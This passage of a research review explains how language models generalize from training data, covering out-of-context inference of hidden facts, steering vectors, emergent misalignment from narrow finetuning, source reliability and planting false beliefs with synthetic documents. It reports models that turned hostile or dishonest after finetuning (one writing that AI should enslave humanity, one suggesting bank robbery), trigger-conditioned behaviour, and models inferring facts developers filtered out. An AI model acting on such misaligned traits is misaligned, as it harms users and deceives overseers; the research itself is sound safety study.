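This explanation also fits the success with City 50337. Knowing that the city is Paris helps to predict every distance in the training data, so next-word training favors weights that encode it. The evidence about City 50337 is also repeated across many documents, while each part of Tom's story appeared in one text with one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models often can't recall such unrepeated facts. A model can forget hundreds of distances to City 50337 and still have enough evidence to identify Paris. These experiments suggest that models tend to learn a latent fact when it makes many documents easier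 to predict, and that they have difficulty combining arbitrary details that each appear once.

### A new label for an old concept

Some readers thought the results were less surprising than they looked. One reader, commenting on Treutlein and colleagues' announcement on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, described a function task in three steps. The early layers process the made-up name, slightly later layers activate the idea of a function such as x − 176, and the remaining layers produce whatever output suits that idea. Pretraining has already built the last two steps, since any such model can discuss x − 176 when a user mentions it. On this view, finetuning only has to strengthen the link between the name and an existing concept, a little at a time, and "reasoning" is a dubious word for that process.

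Treutlein and colleagues replied that this explanation made sense, but that their models were much more reliable at predicting new training examples than at stating the latent fact. If finetuning just connected the name to the right concept, a model that could predict a function's outputs should usually be able to define the function too. One of the researchers then compared the two abilities across models and functions, using inputs outside the training range, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One model gave the right output for 1.75x on 82 percent of these inputs, but its definitions included 3.5x, 2x and 1.5x.

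The objection is still probably right about much of the mechanism. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues use a similar idea as a method in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They train only the input vectors of new tokens on statements such as a < b and b < c, then test the model on questions it was not trained on, such as whether a < c.

But even if finetuning only connects a name to a concept, the model still has to pick the right concept from the thousands of cities it knows. No training document identifies City 50337 as Paris, so the model has to combine the documents to work it out, whether or not one calls that reasoning. The objection does suggest that a model may be able to infer only facts it can already represent, though these can include combinations it has never seen. Another commenter worried that models could use inferred concepts to form further ones, which would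 be hard for people to identify. These experiments did not test that.

### One added vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside a finetuned model to see what had changed. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and a common finetuning method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. If W is a matrix of weights, the finetuned model uses

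W + B A

where A and B are narrow matrices (leaving out a fixed scaling factor). If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 64, as in this study, A and B together contain about half a million.

The product B A can, in principle, change the model's computation differently for every text. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on a single layer and recorded what it added to that layer's output for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of an enemy fleet. For almost every pair of tokens, the two additions pointed along nearly the same line. So LoRA had learned to add roughly the same list of numbers, scaled by different amounts, whatever the text was about.

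Researchers call such a list a steering vector. If h is the model's list of numbers at some position in a layer, steering replaces it with

h + v

where v is the same every time. People have used steering vectors for years to push a model towards some topic or manner. Wang and colleagues checked whether one would be enough to produce the inference. They extracted the common direction from the LoRA training and added it to the original model, and this worked on the function task, though less well and less reliably than LoRA. They also trained a steering vector from scratch, adding it only where the code name appeared in the text. On the city and function tasks, this did as well as LoRA or better. Similar results held for a model finetuned to choose risky options, which belongs with the broader changes of character that finetuning can cause.

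A single vector can make the model name the hidden city, even though it can't hold a list of distances or a new procedure for geography. This is good evidence that finetuning mostly directs the model to knowledge it already has, as the commenter on the Alignment Forum and Wang et al. hypothesized.

That explanation doesn't predict which vector the model learns, though. To make the model treat "City 12345" as London, you could subtract the numbers it computes for "City 12345" from those it computes for "London", then add the difference. Wang and colleagues calculated this vector, and adding it in the early layers worked well. But the vectors learned in training were very different from it, and also differed from one another when the researchers repeated the training with new random starting points. Many different vectors seem to have the same effect, and it isn't clear what they have in common.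 The researchers also couldn't interpret the vector for Tokyo, whose closest vocabulary entries had nothing to do with the city.

Another limit appeared when the latent fact was conditional. The researchers trained the model to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. A steering vector learned this almost perfectly, even though the same vector was added in every prompt, possibly because it made the last position attend to any trigger present. But when the researchers asked the steered model whether it had such a trigger, it did worse than the original model. LoRA failed in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether some latent facts are too complicated for a steering vector.

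On the city and function tasks, LoRA on one well-chosen layer produced inference, while LoRA on all layers produced hardly any. Training all layers probably gave the model enough freedom to fit the examples without connecting them to a concept. The choice of layer also mattered, since only layers 14 to 16 gave non-trivial results for Tokyo.

### Raul and the French speakers of Paris

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same mechanism produces both valid and false inferences when a model draws conclusions that nobody wrote down. Suppose a model trains on the sentences "Alice lives in Paris", "Alice speaks French" and "Raul lives in Paris". It can then reasonably infer that Raul speaks French. If the second sentence is instead "Alice codes in Java", the same process leads the model to infer that Raul codes in Java, for which there is no good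 reason.

To test this, Huang and colleagues finetuned five open models on facts about invented people. They paired each of five facts with one of five implications, for example a city with a language. The training data stated both the fact and its implication for one in five people, and only the fact for the others. The models then had to supply the missing implication. One set of pairs matched the real world, such as Paris with French, while the others were arbitrary, including cities paired with the wrong languages.

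A model ranks all ten facts and implications by probability, and the score is the average position of the intended answer, counting first place as 0. A model that ranked the languages first, but in random order, would average 2.

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
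| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All the models learned the true pairs almost perfectly, helped by what they knew from pretraining. They also picked up most of the arbitrary pairs, with 17 of the 20 scores below 2, but the strength of the effect varies a lot, and Qwen showed no sign of it on two of the arbitrary sets. "Hallucination" is a harsh word for some of these answers. If everyone in Paris whose programming language you know uses Java, Java is a fair guess for Raul. But a model may state that guess the same way it states a fact it has read.

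Four fully described people per pair could be enough. To explain why models need so few examples, Huang and colleagues analyzed a much simpler model, a transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward part. If the attention is held fixed, the model amounts to a table W of scores, with a row for each answer and a column for each person and each relation. Its score for an answer is

score(answer) = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation)

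Training can adjust the entries of W directly, or it can adjust two matrices whose product is W, as in real transformers. Both versions can represent the same tables, and both learned the training facts perfectly in the experiments, but only the two-matrix version supplied the missing implications.

The difference lies in which of many possible tables training arrives at. Training W directly leads towards the table with the smallest sum of squared entries that still gets every training fact right. Training the two matrices leads towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is small when a few patterns account for the whole table. A corner of such a table shows the effect:

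| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The training data don't include x, the entry that links Raul to French. The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest when x is 0, so a model that minimizes it learns nothing about Raul's language. The nuclear norm of this table, for x between 0 and 1, is √(5 − 2x + x²). It falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, where Raul's column is the same as Alice's. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore copies Alice's pattern to Raul, including French.

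Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for the full model. If training facts have a margin of at least 1 between the right answer's score and any wrong one's, the margin for a missing implication is at least

min(√(m / k), 1)

where m is the number of people per pair with both statements and k the number with only the fact. With 4 and 16 people, as in a 20 percent split, the margin is at least 0.5. It is above zero even if m is 1. Nothing in the formula depends on whether living in Paris causes anyone to speak French or use Java, so the model links them either way.

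The proof shows that ordinary training can fill in unstated facts without any step that checks whether they follow from the stated ones. But it covers a far simpler model than those in the table, and its two-matrix version assumes fixed attention. It also doesn't explain why Qwen failed on some pairs, or how a link learned this way competes with what a model learned in pretraining.

### What deleting a fact leaves behind

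Treutlein and colleagues began with the concern that a developer could remove dangerous passages from the training corpus, to keep a model from helping with biological weapons, and the model might still piece together the missing information. It could do this from any hints left in other documents, such as descriptions of ordinary laboratory procedures.

The City 50337 experiment shows that, in principle, a model can still learn a fact after a developer filters out every explicit statement of it. The training data never included the sentence "City 50337 is Paris", so a filter searching for it would have found nothing. Removing half of the distances at random would still have left far more than enough to identify the city. To remove the fact, a developer would have to recognize that the distances together reveal the city, even though each one looks harmless on its own.

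Inferring a hidden city is much easier, however, than inferring how to make a weapon. Each hidden city or function was a single, simple thing that the model could already represent, and thousands of examples in a uniform format pointed to it. Instructions for making a pathogen involve many steps, and their traces in a corpus are rare and mixed with irrelevant text. The researchers thought 2024 models were unlikely to be able to make safety-relevant inferences this way, but they expected the ability to improve with scale. They also noted that the variety of pretraining data might help a model as well as hinder it. Their experiments used finetuning, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

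A commenter on Treutlein and colleagues' announcement suggested using influence functions to find the documents behind an unwanted inference, removing them, and retraining, which would take a great deal of computation for a large model. The researchers replied that unlearning might take much less. Shone and Dunlap have since found that most unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide knowledge without removing it.

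A capable model may also work out a missing fact while answering, by writing a chain of thought from general knowledge that no developer would want to delete. The researchers pointed out that a second model can read this reasoning and stop the first. If the model inferred the fact during training, there is no such text to check, so the developer would have to think of the right question to ask the model.

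## Old bird names: a narrow lesson that changes behaviour everywhere

Finetuning a model on a narrow topic can change how it answers unrelated questions. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to call bird species by obsolete 19th-century names. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. When the researchers asked how many states there are in the US, it said 38. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

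### 208 bird names

The dataset contained only 208 examples, and the model trained on each three times. Every user message asked for a bird species, and every answer was an outdated name from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". No example mentioned a date, a government or a machine.

Betley and colleagues use "persona" for any set of behaviors that share the assumption that it is the 19th century, and they don't claim that the model took on one coherent character. The model's answer that the US has 38 states fits this loose description. The US had 26 states when Audubon's book came out and 38 only between 1876 and 1889, so the model had not simply adopted the date of the book.

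They call the effect weird generalization: a model trained on new behavior in a very narrow setting extends it far beyond that setting. A model trained to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Personal details can have a similar effect. As with the distances to Paris, no single example is enough to identify the answer. Each detail may look harmless and fit many people, but a model trained on enough of them may take on the persona of the one well-known person who fits them all.

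Betley and colleagues ran all the experiments on GPT-4.1 and repeated some on open models to check that the effect was not specific to one system. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reported a much weaker effect in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, which they finetuned on 600 examples built from the same 208 names. At most 10 percent of the answers to general questions showed a 19th-century persona. Their requests also included a user's name, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the original experiment.

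### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues see the bird result as part of a wider phenomenon that includes emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on bad behavior in one narrow task makes it give harmful or hostile answers in general. An earlier team, also led by Betley, discovered this by finetuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code answered with insecure code. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, which *Nature* published in January 2026, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. In one of these answers, it wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity.

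*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes controls in which the effect did not appear after finetuning on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. Insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect. What the code implies about the person supplying it seems to matter. Someone who quietly gives a customer unsafe code is behaving badly, unlike a teacher who shows it to a class.

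Finetuning on bad advice in a single field can also cause broad misalignment, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Finetuning on the incorrect answers had this effect in every field, and finetuning on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect can't be only a loss of that training.

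Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models. They finetuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in one field, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

| Model | After harmful medical advice | After harmful legal advice | After harmful security advice | Highest rate after good advice |
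|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

### Why a whole century

The leading explanation is that pretraining links traits that occur together in text. Writers who used Audubon's bird names also wrote about telegraphs and a smaller United States. Finetuning can therefore fit the bird examples by strengthening a type of speaker that the model already represents.

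Betley and colleagues express this in terms of probability. They compare a modern assistant, a speaker from the 19th century, and an assistant that is modern except when someone asks about birds. The comparison follows Bayes' rule:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

The first factor on the right is how likely a persona is to give the answers in the training data. The second is how readily the model would adopt that persona before finetuning. A modern assistant would hardly ever answer only with outdated names. But even if it were half as likely as the 19th-century speaker to give each one, the 19th-century speaker would be 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², times as likely to give all 208 answers. That ratio would outweigh almost any initial preference for the modern assistant.

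A 19th-century speaker and an assistant that is old-fashioned only about birds would give the same 208 answers, so which one the model learns depends on P(persona). Betley and colleagues point out that pretraining includes many texts by 19th-century speakers, real and fictional, but presumably none by someone who speaks that way only when naming birds. A short finetuning run with LoRA also keeps the model close to the representations it already has.

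Finetuning adjusts weights without calculating any of these probabilities, so the argument holds only if finetuning reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. Research on emergent misalignment provides some evidence that it does. Betley and colleagues cite work by Turner and others, who found that, at the same level of training performance, a model needed a larger change to its weights to give bad advice only about medicine than to become misaligned in general. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning-rate schedules while finetuning a model on risky financial advice. None produced a model that fit the advice as well but was much less misaligned elsewhere.

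This explanation came after the results, and Betley and colleagues say they have no general theory of which narrow datasets will have which broad effects.

### Features for villains

If finetuning strengthens a persona that pretraining created, researchers should be able to find that persona inside the model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it with a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after finetuning it on bad advice, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their activation grew. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, one at a time.

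Ten features strongly affected misalignment. The researchers named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the finetuned models suppressed such answers. In separate experiments, the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers, and its chains of thought sometimes mentioned a new character, such as a "bad boy persona".

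Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature normally responds to attempts to talk a chatbot into an "evil" mode. Adding this feature to a model finetuned on good advice made 62 percent of the answers misaligned, more than any of the finetuning runs did. They also tested 50 randomly chosen features in three of the models, and these almost never produced coherent misaligned answers.

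To find out which text such features respond to, Vetter and colleagues ran the models over a million web documents from the Olmo 3 training data. The documents that activated the features most were often about villains, domination or manipulation, and many came from blogs and fan pages. The Olmo documents are a stand-in, because the developers of the four models have not released their training data. Strong activation doesn't prove that similar documents created the features.

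In the next experiment, Vetter and colleagues finetuned three of the models on cleaned-up versions of these documents, adding a matching question to each. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, and about a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. When the researchers instead used new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4 percent, with far fewer incoherent answers. They suggest that finetuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role. A model can learn about a villain from a fan page, but when the villainous text is a reply to a user's question, the model also learns something about the assistant.

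Human-written text can have the effect in other circumstances. Zhang and colleagues finetuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. Popular chemistry answers don't seem villainous, so some of the misalignment may come from finetuning weakening earlier safety training, which other researchers have observed even with harmless data.

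None of these features is specific to the 19th century. The closest evidence for the harmless cases comes from the model trained on Israeli dishes. Betley and colleagues found that features related to Israel in general had become more active in that model, but not those related to Israeli food.

### Sports teams and politics

If traits that occur together in text also spread together in finetuning, a model that learns to support teams from the American South should also become more politically conservative. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, a January 2026 study by Owen Terry, tested this prediction. Terry finetuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples in which the assistant names a Southern team as its favorite, and a second copy on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Both models rated their agreement with nine political positions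 on a scale from 0 to 9.

The original model gave the same number at least 95 percent of the time on eight of the nine questions, while the finetuned models spread their answers widely. Both finetuned models sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original almost always answered 9. But finetuning did not make the Southern model more conservative or the coastal one more liberal. The two gave similar answers to most questions, and both moved towards supporting gun rights as well as abortion.

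The two models changed in much the same way, so the region of the teams probably wasn't responsible. Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to state opinions, since the original model usually says it has none. The changes may also be noise. When Terry asked the models to explain their more extreme ratings, some answers were nonsense, and one said that the rating "should have been a 9". The result is a reason to be cautious about the persona explanation, which sounds equally convincing whether or not an effect happens.

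### Which data and which models

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training data. Before finetuning, they measured how far 822 real user prompts were from the average training prompt in the model's internal representations. They then finetuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data got worse answers. (They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise.)

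The format of the data matters for the same reason. When Li and colleagues kept the content but changed the format, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. The test questions look like requests for advice, which helps explain why insecure code often has a weaker effect than bad advice.

They also compared finetuned models with models that were only prompted to be evil. The prompted models showed no consistent relationship between distance and harmfulness. This is good evidence against the idea that finetuning switches the model to one evil character in every conversation. It is weaker evidence against persona features in general, because Wang and colleagues found ten features that control misalignment, and Vetter and colleagues found that different features produce different kinds of it.

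Li and colleagues showed that these internal changes differ between datasets. A version of Olmo finetuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing the direction in its activations linked to misalignment reduced the rate to 1.3 percent. In a version finetuned on insecure code, removing the corresponding direction raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

Differences between models are easier to predict once researchers know how well each model learned the training behavior. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five open models on unsafe or flattering answers in one field, varying the settings, and measured how often the same behavior appeared in other fields. The results fell close to a line:

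probit(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in the training field)

The probit function turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. Suppose α is −1.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions would give them to about 7 percent of questions in the other field, and a model with a medical rate of 84 percent would have a rate of about 16 percent in the other field. For each pair of fields, most of the models fell near the same line, so much of the difference between them came from how strongly they had learned the training behavior.

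OLMo 3 7B was a partial exception. After the models were trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others, and nobody has explained why. Mukherjee and colleagues also reduced the spread of unsafe advice by finetuning only the last three layers. So a mostly narrow solution exists, but ordinary finetuning of the whole model doesn't produce it.

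A lesson also seems to spread further when the model learns it in its usual persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models to behave badly under a particular instruction, such as one describing a competitor, and the bad behavior stayed mostly within that context. When the models were first trained to write under the instruction as they normally would without it, the later bad behavior spread much more widely.

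Another finding may be less solid than it looked. Wang and colleagues reported that finetuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that models recovered almost immediately, but attributed this largely to differences in answer length between the two datasets. When the lengths were matched, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior.

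People are still poor at predicting these effects from the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, collected 6,575 small datasets that each cause one of eight unexpected behaviors, including a 19th-century persona. They asked 21 machine learning researchers to guess which behavior a dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, while a leading language model was right 86 percent of the time. (Random guesses did so well because many datasets cause several of the behaviors.)

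Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72 percent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tested. This suggests that the data largely determines the effect. However, the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict were less likely to have the same effect on other models, and some did not produce their effect when the researchers repeated the finetuning.

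### Traces that ordinary training doesn't leave

Almost all of this evidence comes from models finetuned on small sets of very similar examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, warn that such models may be a poor guide to broader training. They studied 33 narrowly finetuned models, including six with emergent misalignment. For each one, they ran the original and finetuned versions on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the differences in activations.

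These texts were unrelated to the finetuning, but the differences still revealed its subject. Adding the average difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice made it write about high-growth stocks when prompted for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Minder and colleagues then gave the differences to an AI agent, which identified the general subject of the finetuning for 30 of the 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 percent of them, even with ten times as many questions.

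Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every example is about the same thing, the model can lower its error by representing that thing regardless of the text it is reading. When they removed the constant difference, the models became worse at predicting their finetuning data, and two of the three models they tested this way became better at predicting ordinary web text.

Mixing in other text made the traces much weaker. One ordinary web document for every ten finetuning examples had a clear effect, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The traces were small or absent after the broad finetuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. Pretraining is even more varied, with thousands of unrelated documents contributing to each step. But in the bird experiment, every example pushed the weights towards the same century,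 and no other data counteracted this. The experiment shows that a model can extend a narrow lesson to everything it writes, but not how often this happens when the lesson is a tiny part of a large corpus.

It can happen outside the laboratory, though. Ye and colleagues cite a case at Anthropic, where a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the next version's training.

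## Reliable and unreliable sources: how much a document counts

A training corpus contains contradictory text. Old pages name a town's former mayor and newer ones name the current mayor, and a forum post repeats a myth that an encyclopedia corrects. The training program treats all of this text alike, and no label marks the true version, yet a model usually gives one answer. That answer could depend on how often each version appears, where it comes from, how late in training the model processes it, or how well it fits what the model has already learned.

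### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

A model might weight claims by how often they appear, because next-token training pushes it to match the proportions in its corpus. If 90 documents name one mayor and 10 name another, the model's average error is lowest when it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that a test can easily make a model seem to prefer true answers when it has no such preference. Some experiments seemed to show this preference even when false answers were just as common as true ones. Suppose half the documents give the correct answer, and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these proportions gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the correct answer wins every comparison with a single wrong one.

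With a measure that removes this advantage, the paper still found a modest preference for correct answers, 59.0 percent, in a model with 86 million parameters trained on random errors. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. The title suggests that a preference might appear because one rule can generate all the correct answers, while random errors have to be stored one by one. Errors competed much better with correct answers when they also followed a rule the model could learn, and the preference disappeared. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the score moved from 5 points above chance to 7 points below it, though the correct answer still had a higher probability than the particular error the rule picked.

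### Two meaningless tags

People also judge a claim by its source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether training can produce something similar by building two artificial sources and controlling how reliable each was.

The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training examples were questions and answers about the strings ("What did xyz do?" "Queen"). Others were definitions that linked a string to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so pretraining had given them no meaning.

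In the first stage, the researchers finetuned Pythia 2.8B on a mix of definitions and questions, each in a separate example. For 1,000 people, the definition had the reliable tag and agreed with the questions. For another 1,000, the definition had the unreliable tag and was wrong. For example, the definition of "abc" was Socrates, while the questions described a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century.

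The second stage contained only definitions, all about new people. The definitions with the unreliable tag were now as accurate as the others, and the model saw no questions that could help it learn which to use. The researchers then asked it about the new strings. If "bgn" was Darwin and "qwe" was Marie Curie, a model that used both definitions would answer "scientist" when asked for either one's occupation.

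The model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant", based on results averaged over 20 runs with new tags and strings each time. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind a string. Training error was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model had stored the text of both, and the tag affected how far it used that text to answer questions.

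The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, without any special training method. They varied the setup in several ways:

- **Imperfect tags.** When the tags predicted accuracy no better than chance, the model ignored them. When they were right 95 percent of the time, the model relied on false definitions with the reliable tag more than on true ones with the unreliable tag.
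- **Word order.** The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, as the reversal curse would predict.
- **Model size.** Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size.
- **No pretraining.** A small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle also showed it, though weakly.

When the researchers asked for the names directly, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. This complicates the idea that the model had come to rely on a good source. The researchers couldn't explain the result, and it didn't appear when they combined the two stages. The model may have learned, in part, to discount the unreliable tag.

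### Why a tag could change learning

In the standard setup, the model probably doesn't look up a definition's source tag when it answers a question and use it to ignore unreliable definitions. A probe on the model's activations while it processed a question couldn't detect which tag the definition had carried.

Their preferred explanation is about gradients. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same person. A training step on the definition, with learning rate η, changes the error on the question by approximately

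−η (g_q · g_d)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also lowers the error on the question. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition perfectly without getting better at answering. After the first stage, before any training on the new people, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those of the matching questions.

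This shows that the first stage prepared the model to learn more from one source, but it doesn't show what produced the alignment. One proposed cause is the known tendency of small-batch training to favor weights for which different examples have similar gradients. The effect weakened with larger batches, but performance in general also got worse. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation, and they used only artificial data.

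### A hundred million strangers

A source can also be useful because it covers facts that recur in the training data. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed two sets of invented biographies. One eighth of the training tokens described people whose facts appeared 100 times each, in varied wording. The other seven eighths were "junk", biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that each person appeared about once, if at all. The junk wasn't false, but its facts appeared too rarely for the model to learn them.

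The table shows how much the models stored about the useful people, compared with models trained for 100 exposures without any junk.

| Other seven eighths of the training text | Exposures per useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 100 million people | 100 | 1/20 |
| Same | 300 | 1/3 |
| Same | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Biographies of 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | 100 | no loss |
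| Biographies of 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 1/2 |
| Same, with the marker | 300 | no loss |

In the first row, the models were trained on the useful facts as many times as in clean training, and on eight times as much text in total, but they stored a twentieth as much knowledge. Adding one special token to the start of each useful biography recovered most of the loss, without any explanation of what the token meant.

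Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which sources are rich in knowledge and give them priority. A simplified calculation shows why a marker would help. There were 300 universities, so a model that knows nothing about a person has an error of log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, when it predicts the university. Suppose it has half learned the useful people and gives its best guess a probability of 0.5, spreading the rest over the other 299. A right guess costs 1 bit and a wrong one about 9.2. If it can't yet tell useful names from junk names, it is right for one biography in eight, and its average error is

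(1 × 1 + 7 × 9.2) / 8 ≈ 8.2 bits

This is almost the same loss the model would get by guessing blindly, so training hardly favors recall. With a marker, the model can predict confidently on marked text and guess evenly elsewhere, which lowers the average loss to 7.3 bits.

The repeated junk did no harm, probably because information about 1,000 people uses very little of the model's capacity. Once the model has learned it, its errors on that text are close to zero, and so are the gradients.

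The experiment marked only the useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of every document would have the same benefit, and others have since tried this on real web text.

### Web addresses in front of web pages

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with each document's web address placed before its text matched a model trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found the same reduction in training data with quality scores, but only when the scores were fine-grained, so a label's level of detail seems to matter more than its type.

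These gains are consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's account but don't confirm it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which also used web addresses, attributes the benefit to grouping documents by source or topic. It suggests that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or may only form a better organized representation of the corpus without learning which groups are good.

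*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels improved results on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones. Users don't normally supply a web address with a question, so the model probably has to infer the type of source from the prompt, and a short prompt offers few clues.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

How a new claim fits with existing knowledge matters most when someone tries to replace that knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens, that took the falsehood for granted. One set consisted of textbooks, news articles and papers in which people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then finetuned Llama on these documents, mixed with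 an equal number of ordinary web pages to stop it from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated conversations.

The researchers say a model believes a planted fact when its behavior and internal representations resemble those for facts learned in pretraining. The model had to apply the planted fact in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It also had to keep treating the fact as true when the researchers told it that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the fact over several turns.

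Most planted facts passed the tests, and some models defended them when challenged, using details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one test, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B produced a chain of thought that included the common advice of 350°F but still ended with 450°F.

Training worked much less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question, which explained about 60 percent of the variation on most measures. Adding more documents made the most difference for implausible facts. For plausible facts, 10,000 documents were enough for high scores on direct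 questions.

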